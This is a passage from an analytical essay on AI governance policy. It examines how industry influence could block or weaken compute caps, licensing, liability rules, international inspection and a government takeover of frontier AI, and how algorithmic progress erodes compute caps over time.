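But multiplying the chances like this is misleading, because industry influence usually affects several approvals together. A super PAC can threaten members of both houses, and a fall in share prices worries the president and Congress at the same time. If the industry reduced all five chances from 0.8 to 0.5, the chance of getting every approval would be only 0.03. That is worse than losing most of the Senate's support, even though each approval would still have an even chance.

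The connection between approvals can also help a plan. In an extreme case, there might be an 80 percent chance that the government is independent and approves everything, and a 20 percent chance that it is captured and approves nothing. The whole plan would then have an 80 percent chance of approval, and so would each step, still. Real governments fall somewhere between this case and one where the chances of each approval are multiplied together, so a long list of approvals isn't by itself a reason to give up on a plan.

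The government's lack of independence affects where supporters should spend their effort. Multiplying five approval probabilities of 0.8 gives a total of 0.33. Raising one of them to 0.9 increases the total only to 0.37, while raising all five increases it to 0.59. A persuasive briefing for one committee raises only one probability. Limits on election spending, or a technical staff independent of the companies, might come closer to raising all five, though politicians whom the companies can influence would have to approve these measures too.

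### What a looser cap gives away

Weakening a compute cap has an effect that is easier to measure than that of blocking one. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. After *t* years, a training run of a given size achieves what once took 3ᵗ times as much computation. A cap ten times looser therefore permits immediately what the original cap would permit after about 2.1 years (3ᵗ = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 3).

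A lobbyist who gets the cap raised tenfold gains the companies about two years, which very few voters would guess from the exponents. By the same calculation, the thousandfold difference between MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ and Aguirre's of 10²⁷ amounts to 6.3 years.

An annual factor of three may be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If it falls tenfold, a year of progress has the same effect as using ten times more computation. Ten is also near the middle, on a logarithmic scale, of Barnett's range of 3 to 60.

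The 60× figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the minimum training computation needed to reach each level of capability fell. At that rate, algorithmic progress makes up for a tenfold difference in computation in less than seven months. The calculation depends partly on subjective weights for different capability levels, so it would be unwise to base a law on it.

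At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a factor of only 1.6 a year, which would make the extra zero worth 4.9 years. But that estimate holds training data and model size fixed. Epoch AI suspects that most of the progress comes from better data, and a compute cap doesn't stop companies from improving their data. So 1.6 is probably too low for judging a cap.

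When efficiency improves faster, loosening the cap gains a company less time, but only because the original cap also loses its effect sooner. If efficiency improved 60-fold each year, MIRI's strict cap would after 20 months allow AI as capable as Aguirre's much looser cap allows today. The starting figure would then matter less than who could lower it, and how quickly. A clever company might accept a strict figure in public and quietly fight over the procedure for changing it.

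Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. If a regulator reviewed its cap every two years, one such invention could leave the cap badly out of date.

However, a cap might slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that some algorithms outperform older ones mainly when developers use more computation. If so, past gains partly reflect growing computing budgets, and a cap would last longer than historical rates of progress imply. The extra zero would also help companies more, because it would let them benefit from algorithms that the original cap had made much less useful.

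Limits on running models also weaken as algorithms improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares the cost of getting the same benchmark score at different dates and, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after about two years, a system held to Aguirre's speed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second could do work that once needed ten times that speed.

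### Caps, licences, liability, inspectors and takeovers

International inspection is the easiest of the plans' measures to block because it needs the president's support, other American approvals and a foreign government's agreement. Barnett also expects company influence to make states more likely to refuse inspectors. A compute cap needs fewer people's consent, but it would hurt every leading developer at once and might unite companies that otherwise disagree.

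Licensing divides developers more, because an established developer may hope to get a licence that its rivals can't. Liability is already partly available, because victims and attorneys general can sue under existing laws. Strict liability for AI would need new legislation or a bold court.

A government takeover may be the hardest measure to block, partly because companies would gain from it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the president might do it without literally nationalising any company, by using the Defense Production Act to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* asserts much more confidently that the president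 can use the act to take control of a company whenever he pleases. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic but did not do so, which suggests that using it this way is not that simple.

Caps are the most exposed to weakening. A regulator can weaken a cap simply by not updating it, and companies can also challenge its definitions. A licence holds up better because companies can't train a model if the regulator does nothing, as long as the law doesn't approve applications automatically after a deadline. Legislators would have to repeal strict liability in public, though a generous safe harbour could remove much of its force before the first lawsuit.

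Foreign inspectors are harder for companies to influence than any domestic regulator. The American and Chinese governments are less likely to both give in to industry than the House and the Senate are, unless both governments want to let their companies go further with AI.

Inspection can also become less effective while everyone obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines *Plan A*'s second pause, from 2035 to 2040. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so each year a secret project could overtake the most advanced permitted AI in less time. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a deal broke down, the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began. With ten times as much, a secret training run that once took 20 months could take two. Chip makers that lobbied only to keep selling chips would therefore leave inspectors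 less time to detect cheating.

Much of this order reverses when the plans are ranked by how easily they can be redirected. A takeover is by far the easiest to redirect, since officials choose which company leads the project and who gets its rivals' computers. Licences come next, because an official decides each application. Caps treat companies alike, although they protect whichever company trained the best model before the caps took effect. Liability is probably the hardest to redirect, because anyone with a provable injury can sue without a minister's approval.

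Leading companies therefore have strong reason to block caps and liability, the instruments that are hardest to turn into favours. This is a good reason to combine them with licensing, which some companies might accept. A cap above the licensing threshold would stop a favoured company as well as its rivals, and victims could still sue if the regulator let the cap go out of date.

### Whether licensing protects large companies

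The most serious objection to licensing is that it would help the companies it is supposed to restrain. A long risk plan costs a large developer very little compared with its income, but might use up a newcomer's budget. The truckers Stigler studied benefited from licences for the same reason. If Stigler was right that industries seek to control entry, a campaign for AI licensing might end with OpenAI and Google setting the requirements for a licence.

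For the very largest models, paperwork hardly changes who can compete, because so few companies can pay for the computing power. ControlAI's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 1047 paired 10²⁶ FLOP with a cost of $100 million, which implies that a training run at ControlAI's threshold would cost about $10 million. Many start-ups could raise that sum, but some would struggle to produce an elaborate safety case as well. The objection is therefore partly right about medium-sized developers. Aguirre's safe harbour for models well below the caps would burden them much less.

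OpenAI's behaviour is evidence against the simplest version of the objection. The company praised licensing in 2023, when no bill contained it, but its 2026 blueprint would deny the government any power to block a model. If OpenAI expected licensing to stop only its competitors, it would surely want a regulator that could refuse licences.

Limiting the number of trucking companies gave the public less choice and probably raised freight prices, with no safety benefit to justify the limit. In AI, a similar limit might make everyone safer if competition pushes developers to take risks with superintelligence. But six licensed companies would find it easier to organise than 60, so a licensing system could strengthen the lobbying to weaken it.

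Licensing is defensible if existing developers can also lose from it. They would need to face a cap that no licence lets them exceed, and the regulator would need to publish the reasons for its decisions, so that a rejected newcomer could compare its application with a successful one. *Plan A*'s rule on publishing research would also help, because a new company could learn the leader's methods without hiring its staff. The objection would apply in full to a law that gave existing developers permanent licences and no cap.

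### What a failed plan leaves behind

Some failures let the next government try again. If an American president never proposes MIRI's treaty, no inspections begin and no company gains new powers. If Congress removes the penalties from a liability bill, victims are worse off than they might have been, but a later Congress can restore the penalties. A licensing agency that can't refuse a licence may give people false reassurance, but it has staff who know the subject and could enforce a stronger law if one passed.

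These failures do less harm than the alternatives, but they still do some because AI development continues in the meantime. Barnett classes the influence of AI companies as reversible, but algorithmic progress and the creation of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. If lobbying delays a cap for two years, voters can later remove the politicians who listened to the lobbyists, but they can't undo what researchers learned in that time or prove that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted.

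A compute cap that fails after adoption is somewhat worse if it has already put controls into chips, because the companies or ministries acting as Aguirre's governors could keep their power over other developers' models after the cap lapsed.

MIRI's treaty and *Plan A* would also create systems that a bad government could misuse. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, a critic pointed out that governments could adopt *Plan A*'s monitoring of data centres and drop its privacy protections for customers. The plan's defenders replied that the same objection applied to the other plans, and that *Plan A* at least spreads advanced AI among more companies and countries. A commenter later went further, arguing that any plan designed to avoid concentrating power has an otherwise identical version that gives power to the people carrying it out, and that those people would rationally choose that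 version.

Scher and colleagues also argue that their treaty is better than no agreement. They accept that officials could abuse its tracking of chips and researchers, but expect that without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if the treaty works, but less so if the two governments keep the monitoring and exempt their own secret projects, because the same few people would then control superintelligence and could also watch everyone else.

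Kokotajlo argued to 80,000 Hours that a breakdown of *Plan A* would leave the world no worse off than if there had been no deal. His reasons were that scientists would have learned more about AI by then and that the two sides would destroy each other's new data centres. But American companies and their lenders would own many of those data centres and would have strong reason to press both governments to spare them. If the governments spared the data centres but still distrusted each other, the race would restart with all the extra computing power. Even with *Plan A* in place, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

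A takeover by a captured government would probably be the hardest failure to undo. In *AI 2027*'s better ending, OpenBrain has most of its five rivals' computing power after the merger. If the officials on the committee turned out to be working for OpenBrain, a new president couldn't simply give the contract to another company, as Hegseth could when he fell out with Anthropic. Much of the evidence would be secret, and the people best able to explain it would work for the project.

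Better design could reduce that danger. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Technical staff could start an emergency pause themselves, and dissenters could complain anonymously through a representative. These safeguards are much firmer than the ones Aschenbrenner sketches. But Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts on the board, and most people who know frontier models well work for the companies that would be merging. Congress would also have to create the board before the merger, while the government could still choose among several companies.
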